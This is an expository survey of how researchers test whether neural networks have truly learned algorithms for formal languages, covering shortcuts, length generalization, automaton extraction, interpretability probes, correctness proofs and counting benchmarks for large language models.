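Whether two procedures count as the same depends on how detailed the description is. If the counting program stores its count in binary, the last digit flips at every 1 and equals the remainder after division by two. The counting program, described digit by digit, therefore contains the bit-flipping one. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no precise definition can capture what people mean by "the same algorithm". They discuss a similar case, Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which has one version that uses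 division and another that uses repeated subtraction. On a simple machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions become the same. A later paper with the same main title, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), measures a distance between programs instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. Anyone describing a network's procedure therefore has to specify the level of description, for example "it stores one bit and flips it at every 1".

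### The usual argument

Few papers spell out how they get from a score to an algorithm, but the reasoning usually needs four premises:

1. The model scores highly on strings beyond its training range.
2. No shortcut would score so highly.
3. The model behaves on untested lengths as it does on tested ones.
4. Correct behavior identifies the procedure.

The easiest premise to check is that the model scores highly, provided the score counts whole strings and is compared with a sensible baseline. Otherwise, a format check on Cycle Navigation or a model of a^n b^n that always predicts b can score above 90%. Even a perfect score shows only that the model is right on the tests.

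### Could a shortcut score as well?

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, define a shortcut formally. Let f* be the intended rule, X the set of training strings, and ℓ a measure that gives every rule a length in bits. A shortcut is a rule r for which

$$r(x) = f^*(x)\ \text{ for every } x \in X, \quad\text{and}\quad \ell(r) < \ell(f^*).$$

The measure must satisfy

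$$\sum_f 2^{-\ell(f)} \le 1,$$

which means that at most 2^k rules can have a length of k bits or less. Since a shortcut is shorter than the intended rule, it must be a different rule, and it gives a different answer on some string outside the training set.

Their example is 0^n 1^n, which is a^n b^n in other symbols. If the training set contains all binary strings of up to four symbols, only `01` and `0011` are legal. The rule "accept these two strings and nothing else" fits every training example, and it can be shorter than a general rule that compares the lengths of the two runs. A learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with its data may therefore choose the list and reject `000111`. With training strings of up to 40 symbols, the list needs twenty entries while the general rule stays the same length, so as the strings get longer, the list eventually becomes longer than the general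 rule.

Yang and colleagues also tested how shortcuts affect trained networks. They trained two versions of the same six-layer transformer to evaluate expressions modulo 10, such as add(square(double(2)), 1), which equals 7. One version used chain of thought, writing every intermediate step into a single growing text that it could read in full. The other was recursive. It started a fresh text for each subproblem and passed only the answer back. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers by the length of the worked solution, measured as a multiple of the longest length allowed in training.

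| Relative length | Chain of thought | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0 | 99.3 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5 | 99.3 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 10.6 | 98.6 |
| over 5 | 9.7 | 76.4 |

Scores within the training range don't reveal that the two networks have learned different rules. On longer problems, the chain-of-thought model's accuracy soon falls to about 10%, the rate for uniform guessing. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to shortcuts that rely on text outside the current subproblem, such as copying a number that happens to match the answer. Length may also explain part of the gap between the models, because the recursive model mostly reads short texts of familiar length even when the whole solution is long.

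Longer strings thus expose many shortcuts, but a high score on them can't rule out every alternative. A network that stored all the test strings with their correct answers in a lookup table would get a perfect score, yet it couldn't classify any other string. Even a fairly small network could have room for such a table. The 5,010 test strings in FLaRe average about 250 symbols, so for a binary language they take up about 1.25 million bits, while 64,000 weights of 32 bits each hold about two million. But the network never saw those strings in training, and a table filled in by coin tosses would get every answer right with a probability of only 2^−5010. The lookup table is therefore a serious possibility only if the test strings have leaked into the training data.

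If a network makes no mistakes on 5,010 fresh random test strings, its error rate on untested strings drawn in the same way is below about 0.06%, with 95% confidence. We can infer little from this about its accuracy on types of string that the generator rarely produces, and nothing about strings longer than the generator can produce.

### From tested lengths to all lengths

Suppose a network recognizes a^n b^n perfectly up to n = 1,000 and rejects everything longer. A finite automaton with 2,002 states can do this. Tests up to n = 1,000 cannot distinguish this network from a perfect counter. Tests up to n = 2,000 could, but they would not rule out a network whose limit is 2,000 or higher.

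Philosophers know this problem from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. In Kripke's example, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), a person has never added numbers as large as 57, and a sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. All the person's past answers fit both functions. If the person then gives the right answer for larger numbers, the sceptic can redefine quaddition so that it differs from addition only for numbers too large for anyone to add. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply this argument to benchmarks in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. They argue that a test outside the training range is just another finite set of cases, so success on it does not establish that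 a model has acquired the rule.

Predicting what a network would output is easier than answering the sceptic's question about what a person means, and an experimenter only needs the prediction. David Lewis's reply to the puzzle is also more useful for networks than for people. Lewis held that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quadding means doing something different, and that nothing in the person amounts to an intention to switch. In a network, experimenters can look for a mechanism that would switch rules at 1,000. Critics of such replies object that people know what they mean without inferring it from the simplest explanation of their past answers. This objection doesn't apply to networks, because experimenters have to infer a network's rule anyway.

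Which rule is simpler depends on how one measures simplicity. The description "a^n b^n with n at most 1,000" is longer than "a^n b^n", so the capped rule would not be a shortcut in Yang and colleagues' sense. But the capped rule can be the simpler one if simplicity is measured by the size of a network's weights. In Lan and colleagues' LSTM experiments, for example, penalties on large weights favored a flawed network over an exact counter.

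Tests on short strings can prove that a network is correct at every length if we know a small enough limit on its number of states. By a standard theorem, two finite automata with m and n states that agree on every string of up to m + n − 2 symbols agree on all strings. Parity needs two states, so if we knew that a network had at most ten, we could prove that it computes parity by testing all 2,047 strings of up to ten symbols. Without a known limit, the theorem is useless in practice, because even a single 32-bit number in the network can take about four billion values. The theorem shows why Delétang and colleagues tie claims about arbitrary lengths to extracting the automata inside their networks. An extracted automaton has a known number of states, so the theorem can be applied to the network if the automaton describes it accurately.

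### From behavior to procedure

The two parity programs already show that correct behavior does not identify the procedure. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) shows this with two networks. One contains four noisy parity units connected in a loop, and the other is a chain in which signals only move forward. When an experimenter sets the input and reads the output after a fixed delay, the probability of each answer is the same for both networks, so no number of such trials can tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four gives those odds after about four. The paper also proves that for every recurrent network and any chosen time limit, there is a forward-only network that behaves the same up to that limit.

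Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, an explicit rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked it to write down the state after every step. On five-digit numbers, the model got 90 of 100 sums right, but it also wrote the correct sequence of states for only 24 of those 90. The other 66 correct answers aren't evidence that it carried out the supplied rule. They also don't show which procedure produced the answers, because the written steps may not match the computation inside the model, and a single copying error makes a whole sequence count as wrong.

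Looking inside a network may not settle which algorithm it has learned either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studies a small network trained to compute the parity of two bits (XOR). The researchers found many parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly by themselves, and several interpretations of each part that passed their tests. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues, by contrast, that a network has a single true internal explanation. It distinguishes explanations that merely reproduce a network's outputs from those that match its internal steps. The XOR results show that finding one interpretation that fits is not enough, but they don't prove that no unique explanation exists, because stricter tests might eliminate some of the rival interpretations.

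### Mistakes and different rules

Trained networks often score slightly below 100%, and researchers disagree about whether such a network has learned the rule. Delétang and colleagues regard success on strings much longer than those in training as strong evidence that a network has learned the correct algorithm, even when accuracy declines a little with length. Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, argues that if a rule has no exceptions, a model that makes even occasional mistakes has not learned it, only a statistical pattern that matches it on the training data. Wei points out that a child who understands addition doesn't occasionally answer 5 to 2 + 2.

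If learning a rule means being right on every input, Wei's conclusion follows from the definition. But no physical machine meets that standard, as Wei acknowledges, because every counter eventually runs out of memory. People who understand addition also make mistakes in long sums, and we don't usually conclude that they were never adding.

The usual way to describe such cases is to separate competence from performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behavior matches a standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A procedure that no human would use can still count as competence if it is general, but a giant table of memorized sums can't, because it doesn't help with new sums. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns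 that passing or failing one test does not prove whether a system has a capacity.

Millière and Rathkopf cite an example that counts against Wei's "at all". Researchers trained a transformer on modular addition and found that, while it was still making mistakes on new problems, it had already formed a general circuit that could have solved every problem correctly. Answers it had memorized earlier were interfering with the circuit, and accuracy improved once further training removed them.

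This distinction can be used to excuse any failure as a problem of performance. Millière and Rathkopf suggest checking whether the cause of the failure lies in the parts of the network that explain its successes or somewhere else. In the modular addition network, it lay elsewhere, in the memorized answers. In Weiss and colleagues' example of an LSTM that counts up and down in unequal steps, those steps are the counting mechanism itself. That network noiselessly executes a different rule from a^n b^n, namely "accept if 0.99 times the number of a's is within 0.49 of 0.98 times the number of b's". Whether a failure is one of performance also depends on what the task is meant to test. In a dispute about whether language models can reason by analogy, some researchers blamed failures on the models' trouble with counting letters, but that trouble is what a counting test is meant to detect.

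Philosophers have a matching puzzle about errors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who regularly answers 28 to 19 + 19 could be adding badly, or could be correctly computing a function like addition but without carrying. Piccinini (2015), in *The Importance of Miscomputation*, argues that a good theory of computation must allow for computing wrongly, whether because of a malfunction or a mistake by a designer, programmer or user. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, replies that there are only hardware problems and programming errors, neither of which is a distinct kind of computational failure. On either view, most mistakes of trained networks resemble programming errors, because the hardware does what the weights specify. Piccinini's example is Intel's Pentium chip, which had a bug that affected about one in nine billion random divisions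 by the company's estimate, and so did not implement division by Wei's standard.

Barman and colleagues propose using the shape of a model's decline in accuracy to judge whether it follows a rule or relies on regularities of its training data. They expect a gradual decline in the first case, as memory or precision runs short, and a sudden collapse in the second. The shape is unreliable by itself, because a perfect counter that stores its count in 16 bits fails abruptly past 65,535, and a rule that only compares two totals roughly can get worse slowly. Where accuracy collapses is more informative. A collapse just beyond the training range suggests that the model relied on regularities of that data, while one just past 65,535 suggests that the counter ran out of bits.

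Another test is to change the arithmetic precision while keeping the weights fixed. Switching from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic raises the limit of an LSTM counter with fully open gates to about nine quadrillion, so that limit comes from the arithmetic precision. A network with unequal steps would fail at nearly the same n at either precision. Delétang and colleagues attribute the slight decline in some of their networks to numerical errors, and this test could show whether those errors come from rounding or from slightly wrong weights.

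Wei's own network avoids much of the problem. It repeatedly applies one learned rule to each position and its neighbors, and its states are discrete symbols, so small errors can't build up. After training on 16-digit additions, it scored 100% on numbers with a million digits. That is still a finite test, but a rule over a fixed set of symbols and a fixed number of neighbors has only finitely many cases. Checking that all of them match a correct local procedure for addition would show that the network can add numbers of any length, given enough memory and time.

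## Tests that look past accuracy

An accuracy score alone supports only the weakest of the four claims about algorithms, that a network is right on the tested strings. To test the stronger claims, researchers search for mistakes, check which prefixes a network treats as equivalent, and examine or alter its internal states. In a few cases, they prove that a network is correct on strings of every length.

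### Searching for counterexamples

One misclassified string is enough to refute the claim that a network is right everywhere. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, look for such strings by building a finite automaton that imitates the network. They use L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987:

1. Run short strings through the network and record its answers in a table, with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix.
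2. Treat prefixes with identical rows as one state, and build an automaton from these states.
3. Look for a string on which the automaton and the network disagree.
4. If there is one, use it to extend the table and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

Five strings are enough to build the right automaton for a network that computes parity. The network rejects the empty string, `0` and `11`, and accepts `1` and `10`. Grouping the strings by result gives the automaton's two states and all four transitions.

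Step 3 is the hard part because there are infinitely many strings to compare. Weiss and colleagues use the network's hidden states to guide the search. They divide the space of hidden states into regions, starting with a single region, and treat each region as a state of a second, rougher automaton. They then follow the two automata in parallel, starting with the shortest strings. If the network and the L* automaton disagree on one of these strings, that string is a counterexample.

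A less obvious conflict arises when two prefixes lead to the same region but to different states of the L* automaton. Because that automaton is always as small as possible, some suffix must be accepted from one state and rejected from the other. The researchers add this suffix to both prefixes and run the resulting strings through the network. If the network and the L* automaton classify either string differently, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise, the region was too coarse, and the researchers split it in two.

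The method recovered the exact automaton from networks trained on each of Tomita's seven languages, in under two seconds each. It also exposed mistakes in networks with perfect scores. An LSTM trained to recognize simple e-mail addresses, such as `0@m.com`, scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The method soon found that the LSTM also accepted `25.net`, `5x.nem` and `2hs.net`, none of which contains an @. A search with random strings found no mistakes in 400 seconds, but a random string over the 38 symbols ends in `.net` only about once in two million tries. Strings as short as `25.net` were probably rare in both the training and test sets, because both came from a generator that produced addresses of at least nine characters and made illegal strings by editing them.

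The counterexamples were more useful here than the automaton. After 178 seconds, L* produced an automaton with 134 states that did little better than guessing on the training strings, and the next round ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe this LSTM. L* does not tolerate noise, so an irregular network makes the automaton grow until time runs out.

The same thing happens with a language that isn't regular. The researchers trained a GRU on balanced brackets mixed with letters, and each new counterexample added one more level of nesting to the automaton. At depth eight, the search found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted, although the GRU had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. When step 3 used random strings instead, the automaton never got beyond depth two.

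### When the search finds nothing

If the search ends without a counterexample, the network may still be wrong. Weiss and colleagues warn that agreement between the two automata doesn't guarantee that either matches the network, and in one of their experiments the search stopped at a two-state automaton that was a poor match.

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, adapted automaton extraction to transformers by using the numbers just before the output layer as the hidden state. They trained three transformers on parity with strings of 32 symbols and tested them on strings of 100. Over the last ten positions, the transformers did no better than guessing, yet the extraction returned the correct parity automaton for two of the three. The parity automaton is so small that the search can finish after a few very short strings,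 which the transformers got right. A correct extracted automaton is therefore weak evidence about how a network handles long strings unless the researcher also compares the two on long strings.

*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) trains a recurrent network to imitate a transformer, then extracts an automaton from the recurrent network. The automaton matched the transformer almost perfectly on languages the transformer had learned, and about 90% of the time on languages it had learned imperfectly. Adriaensen and Maene consider the extra network unnecessary and object that the automaton's states correspond to the recurrent network's states rather than the transformer's.

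When extraction works, it can show which wrong rule a network has learned. Adriaensen and Maene trained some transformers only on legal strings. For the language of strings that contain only 1s, these transformers were wrong at all of the last ten positions in the long test. The extracted automata matched the transformers perfectly and showed that the errors came from the lack of a dead state, a state from which no continuation can make the string legal. A correct automaton enters this state at the first 0 and stays there. The transformers never saw a 0 in training, so they had no examples from which to learn this.

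A common way of scoring next-symbol prediction cannot detect this fault, because it rejects a string at the first symbol that is not among those the network predicted and ignores all later predictions. Adriaensen and Maene conclude that a network can get a perfect score even if it has learned the wrong language. But whether the language is wrong depends on how one uses the network. Anyone who also stops at the first illegal symbol gets the right answer for every string, even if the network's later predictions are wrong.

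### Distinguishing suffixes

A network may predict the next symbol correctly while confusing two prefixes that the rule treats differently. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, gives an exact test for this difference. Two prefixes belong to the same group if no suffix turns one into a valid string and the other into an invalid one. A language is regular exactly when the number of groups is finite, and its smallest deterministic automaton then has one state for each group.

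Dyck-1 shows why looking one symbol ahead is not enough. After both `((` and `(((`, either bracket may come next and the string cannot end yet. The shortest suffix that separates them is `))`, which turns `((` into the legal string `(())` but leaves one bracket open in `((())`. In general, the shortest suffix that separates a prefix with d open brackets from any deeper prefix is d closing brackets. Each depth therefore forms its own group, so there are infinitely many groups and the language is non-regular.

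Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turn the theorem into a test for language models in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They prove that a model that predicts the next symbol perfectly after every legal prefix must have the right language, but show that an almost perfect model can be very far from it.

Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh can make an illegal move only if some column is full. With 1,000 rows, a column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so (1000/1001)^7, or 99.3%, of boards have no full column. The model therefore predicts a legal move in over 99% of states, even though it has no information about the board.

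To measure what such a model misses, Vafa and colleagues compare the continuations that a model allows after two prefixes. Let D be the set of continuations that are legal after the first prefix but not after the second, and let B, the boundary, contain those members of D that have no shorter member of D as their beginning. Let D_m and B_m be the corresponding sets according to the model. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap D_m|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap D|}{|B_m|}.$$

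The distinction test uses prefixes that lead to different states. It measures recall, the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision, the share of the model's differences that are real. The compression test uses prefixes that lead to the same state, so no real differences exist. A pair scores 1 if the model treats both prefixes alike and 0 otherwise.

Because the Connect-4 model never distinguishes one board from another, it has a distinction recall of zero but would get a perfect compression score. Neither test is therefore sufficient on its own.

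### A map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these measures to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training string names a start and a destination, based on real taxi rides, then lists the turns as compass directions. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from the shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. Given new pairs of start and destination, all three produced valid routes at least 96% of the time, and the one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

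The table shows the results in percent. "Location readable" is the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the current intersection from the transformer's internal state.

| Training data | Legal next turn | Location readable | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest routes | 100 | 91 | 10 | 35 | 20 |
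| Shortest routes, altered lengths | 100 | 92 | 5 | 37 | 24 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

By the first two measures, all three trained transformers seem to have learned the map. But the two trained on shortest routes rarely treat two routes to the same place alike, and they miss most of the real differences between places. The one trained on random walks distinguishes places almost perfectly but still fails the compression test half the time.

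The researchers then forced detours on the transformers. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the transformer's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a valid route to the destination. The table shows the percentage of the transformers' routes that were still valid.

| Training data | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
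| Shortest routes, altered lengths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The strings in the shortest-route data average about 40 symbols, so replacing 1% of turns should affect about a third of the routes. The share of valid routes fell by almost that much, which suggests that this transformer rarely recovered from even a single detour.

The transformer trained on random walks handled detours well despite a compression score of only 50%, so a low compression score doesn't always mean that a model is fragile. The compression test is strict, because a pair of prefixes fails if even one continuation is allowed after one prefix and not after the other. Language models give every symbol some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a turn as allowed only if its probability is above 1%. A legal turn that is never part of a shortest route would fall below this cutoff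 even in a model that fitted the shortest-route data perfectly. Some of the low recall may therefore reflect the training data rather than a failure to learn from it.

These measures provide evidence that a network makes the same distinctions as the target automaton, but not of how it makes them. Researchers also need the true automaton to choose the pairs of prefixes and find the real differences. Vafa and colleagues define the measures only for finite automata. Even then the measures can require a lot of computation, and they left out distinction precision when they tested large language models on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that gave enough information to determine the seating, but its compression precision there was only 21%.

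### Reading a network's states

Researchers can also look at a network's internal states. Delétang and colleagues plotted the hidden states of a network trained on parity, reduced to the directions in which they vary most, and found four clusters. A network that works like a finite automaton should produce a small number of tight clusters. The paper gives two explanations of what the clusters record, either the parity of the b's and the last symbol, or the parities of the a's and the b's. The plot doesn't settle which is right, but checking where the strings `a` and `aa` fall could. Both contain no b's and end in a, so they belong to the same cluster under the first explanation and to different clusters under the second.

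Networks with an external memory can be easier to interpret because each operation on the memory is visible. On arithmetic with brackets, the Stack-RNN of Delétang and colleagues pushed its latest result onto the stack when a bracket opened, left the stack alone while it read numbers and operators, and popped the stored result when the bracket closed. These operations are direct evidence of how the network reached its answers. On parity, which needs no stack, the network never pushed anything. The Tape-RNN's use of its memory was harder to interpret, even on string copying, which it solved perfectly.

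In *Fool's Gold* (1994), Kolen warned that an observer can find an automaton in a network that doesn't contain one. One of his examples is a recurrent network with three state units and no input. He started it from a thousand points inside a ball of radius 0.01, and within 50 steps the points had spread over the whole range of states that the network visits. The points in any region that an observer treats as a single state, however small, will eventually spread out like this. The extracted automaton's next state then seems random, although the network is deterministic.

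Kolen's other example is a dot on a spinning wheel. At regular intervals, an observer writes r if the dot is on the right or l if it is on the left. Each turn gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's of nearly the same length. Across wheels of different speeds, these strings form a context-free language. If the observer divides the circle into three regions, the same wheels produce a context-sensitive language. The observer's choice of regions therefore determines the wheels' apparent level in the Chomsky hierarchy.

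These examples mean that clusters can't be treated as states without further checks, but they don't rule out extraction. Researchers can measure whether small differences in a network's state grow. In experiments by Chung and colleagues, disturbances to the state of trained tanh networks shrank within tens of steps, whereas in Kolen's network they grow. Kolen also insists on defining states properly, so that two count as the same only if they lead to the same outputs for all future inputs. Weiss and colleagues' method comes close to this standard because it splits a region only when the network responds differently to the same suffix from two points in that region.

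### Many attention patterns for one language

Many researchers study transformers by looking at attention patterns, which show how much weight each position gives to the others. For bracket languages, a natural pattern would imitate a stack, with each position attending mostly to the last unmatched opening bracket. Earlier researchers had observed such patterns, and Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, tested how common they are by training two-layer transformers on Dyck-2 with at most four levels of nesting.

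All the transformers that Wen and colleagues studied predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy on strings like those in training, but most of their attention patterns did not resemble a stack. They compared 40 networks that differed only in their random starting weights by summing the squared differences between their attention patterns on one prefix. The average difference was 2.20 with positional encodings and 2.27 without them, against 2.85 for completely random patterns.

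A theorem explains this freedom. A matched pair such as `[]` does not affect which brackets may follow, so the contributions of its two brackets must cancel in a correct network. Wen and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions about the network's layers, this cancellation is necessary for perfect prediction at every length, and that it is also sufficient with suitable later layers. Many attention patterns satisfy the condition, including one that gives every position the same weight. Networks restricted to this uniform pattern scored above 99%, even though their attention shows no trace of the brackets.

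Wen and colleagues also prove that you can't tell what a transformer computes from a single weight matrix, because two transformers that compute different functions can share that matrix. Their results don't show that the whole network is unreadable, or that stack-like patterns never occur. The variety also depends on the network's design. When the researchers fixed the first layer to supply only each bracket's type and depth, the average difference fell to 0.24. The networks were also far from perfect on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, so the variety may partly reflect different ways of being approximately right. Penalizing imbalance during training improved their accuracy on these longer strings.

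### Changing the states

A probe can show that information is present in a network's state, but not that the network uses it. In the Manhattan experiment, a probe correctly identified the current intersection 91% of the time from the state of a transformer that performed very poorly after even one detour.

An intervention tests whether a network uses a piece of information by changing it and observing the output. Suppose a probe finds a count inside a network trained on a^n b^n. An experimenter can run the network on `aaa`, replace the supposed count with the one recorded after `aaaaa`, and then feed in b's. If the network uses this count, it should predict the end of the string after five b's. If it still predicts the end after three, the probe has found a value that the network doesn't use for this prediction. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025)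 applies this approach to counting tasks. It looks for an invertible mapping between parts of a network's state and the variables of a symbolic program, and judges the mapping by the network's behavior.

This kind of test requires a guess about which variable to look for. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't. It first rewrites a transformer as a program in D-RASP, a relative of C-RASP, with a separate variable for each path that information can take through the layers. The program is equivalent to the transformer if the transformer's normalization steps can be replaced by linear ones, but it can be very long. A four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent symbol in a string becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines. The method then removes every part it can without changing the output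 much. For this transformer, that left three lines, which compute the share of each symbol and output the symbol with the largest share.

For strings with one kind of bracket and at most four levels of nesting, the extracted program also works with shares. Let o and c be the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far. The program allows

- an opening bracket if o − c < 4,
- a closing bracket if o > c,
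- the end of the string if o = c.

Uniform attention gives only averages, so the program has o/N, c/N and 1/N, where N is the number of symbols, including a start marker. The marker occurs exactly once, so the program uses its share, 1/N, as the unit for measuring the difference between o/N and c/N.

A finite automaton for this language would track the current depth, using five states and a dead state. The transformer reaches the same answers by comparing totals over the whole prefix. The unit 1/N therefore shrinks as the string grows, so limited precision must eventually cause errors. This method also leaves the program without a dead state. After `)(`, it allows the same symbols as after `()`, although no continuation can make the string legal.

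Huang and colleagues could extract programs for nine of the fourteen formal languages on which their transformers generalized to longer strings, and for none of the three on which they did not. This fits the view that networks generalize when they contain a simple program. But the method also failed on five networks that did generalize, so a failed extraction doesn't show that a network has no simple program. They count an extraction as successful if the program's predictions match the transformer's at every scored position on at least 90% of random inputs of up to 150 symbols. The program can therefore differ from the network on up to one in ten of these inputs, and a proof about the program would not carry over to the network.

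### Proving a network correct

Only a proof can establish that a network is right at every length. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) gives such proofs for several networks found by minimizing description length. The networks are small enough to follow by hand.

Their network for a^n b^n keeps its count in one hidden unit. Each a adds 2 to the unit and a constant subtracts 1 at every step, so the count rises by one for each a and falls by one for each b. Three output units score the possible next symbols. To turn the scores into probabilities, the researchers set negative scores to zero and divide the others by their sum. The letter τ stands for a fixed score of about 0.0000003.

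| Symbol just read | Count | Score for a | Score for b | Score for the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 0 | 7/3 | 0 | τ |
| k-th a | k | 7/3 | 1 | τ |
| k-th b, with k < n | n − k | −2/3 | 1 | τ |
| n-th b | 0 | −2/3 | 0 | τ |

During the a's, the scores 7/3 and 1 give probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, which are the true values for the training data. During the b's, another b gets almost all the probability. After the last b, the scores for a and b are both zero, so the end marker gets a probability of 1 even though its score, τ, is tiny. The four rows hold for every k and n, so they cover every string in the language. Every probability is within one millionth of the correct value.

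Lan and colleagues prove similar results for a^n b^n c^n, two other counting languages and binary addition. A proof can also show exactly which part of a task a network has learned. Their Dyck-1 network never allows a closing bracket when none is open, and never allows the string to end while one is still open. It has therefore learned the right set of strings, but it gives them the wrong probabilities. The true probability of opening a new bracket is 0.3 at any depth, while the network's falls as depth increases, to about 0.11 with ten brackets open. Deeply nested strings are so rare that this error barely changes an average score.

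The proofs assume exact arithmetic, so they don't rule out errors once a count is too large for the computer's number format. They also depend on finding a network that is both correct and readable, which is hard even for slightly harder languages. Each search kept a population of 125,000 networks for 25,000 generations, or about three billion candidates. For a^n b^n c^n d^n, the best network reached 99.9% accuracy on the predictable symbols, and the researchers have no proof for it.

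For Dyck-2, Lan and colleagues doubled the search's population and designed a correct 23-unit network by hand to ensure that a solution existed. The search still ended with a network that makes mistakes and has a longer description than the hand-built one, at 148,497 bits against 147,804. They suggest that a stack may be useful only when it is complete, which would leave a search that improves networks in small steps with nothing to guide it there. Ordinary training has a related difficulty, because gradient descent usually leaves an LSTM's counting steps slightly unequal. Such a network fails at some n, so it can't be proved correct.

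## Counting and grammar tests given to large language models

Experimenters who test a large language model by prompting it give up much of the control that makes formal languages useful. Developers rarely publish the huge collection of text a model was trained on, so outsiders can't tell which strings it has seen. Without a known training range, a correct answer on a long string can't show length generalization. The training text also almost certainly includes textbook explanations of languages such as a^n b^n.

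A tokenizer splits the string into tokens, so a large language model reads it in chunks that are often several characters long rather than one symbol at a time. The string `aaaa` may reach one model as a single token and another as four. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a place to store intermediate results. Some can also write and run a program, in which case a counting test only measures whether they can write the one line of code that does the counting.

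A score therefore depends on the prompt, the way the text is split, and the limits on reasoning and tools, as well as on the model. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, to count things such as the cats in a short passage. Its accuracy ranged from 0.1% to 38.8% under four procedures, which differed in how the prompt was wrapped, how long the answer could be, and how many questions were asked. Garcia warns against comparing these figures with one another, but a reader who saw only one could easily mistake it for a measure of the model's ability to count.

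To answer a counting question, a model has to read the items, keep a count and write the number. Researchers can't tell from a wrong answer alone which step failed, so they look for other evidence.

| Step | Sign of trouble at this step |
|---|---|
| Reading the items | the model can't copy the sequence correctly either |
| Holding the count | the correct count can't be found in the model's internal state |
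| Writing the number | the correct count is in the internal state, but the answer is wrong |

### Counting capacity

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) measured how far 205 language models can count. They gave each model a string such as `a, a, a, a`, asked how many times `a` occurs, and told it to return a single integer. The models could not use tools. Each series of questions started with one item and added one item per question, and an answer that was off by one earned no credit.

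Their measure, counting capacity, is the length up to which a model returns the exact count more often than not. The length at the first mistake would be a poor substitute, because that mistake is usually an isolated slip. In 284 of the 296 scans, the model answered correctly at some greater length.

Dai and Fan instead look for the cut that best divides the record into a mostly right part and a mostly wrong part. If c₁ of the first k answers and c₂ of the remaining n − k are right, they choose the k that maximizes

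$$\ell(k) = c_1 \ln p_1 + (k - c_1)\ln(1 - p_1) + c_2 \ln p_2 + (n - k - c_2)\ln(1 - p_2),$$

where p₁ = c₁/k, p₂ = c₂/(n − k), and p₁ must be above one half and p₂ below it. Two success rates always fit at least as well as one, so they accept the cut only if it raises ℓ by more than ln n.

Suppose a model answers one question for each number of items from 1 to 60. It is right up to 40 items, except at 17, and wrong above 40, except at 50. The best cut is at 40, with success rates of 97.5% up to the cut and 5% above it. This cut raises the log-likelihood ℓ from −38.2 to −8.6. The increase of 29.6 is far more than the required 4.1, so the counting capacity is 40.

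A model is unlikely to reach a high capacity by guessing. If it narrowed the count to four numbers and picked one at random, it would be right a quarter of the time, and its chance of being right at more than half of 49 lengths would be below one in a thousand.

Across all scans that ended in wrong answers, the median capacity was 50 items. The highest was 627, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on, although the scans could run to 3,000. The median rose from 35 for models released in 2023, of which there were only four, to 56 for those released in 2026. Over the same period, the median context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew from about 12,000 tokens to a million.

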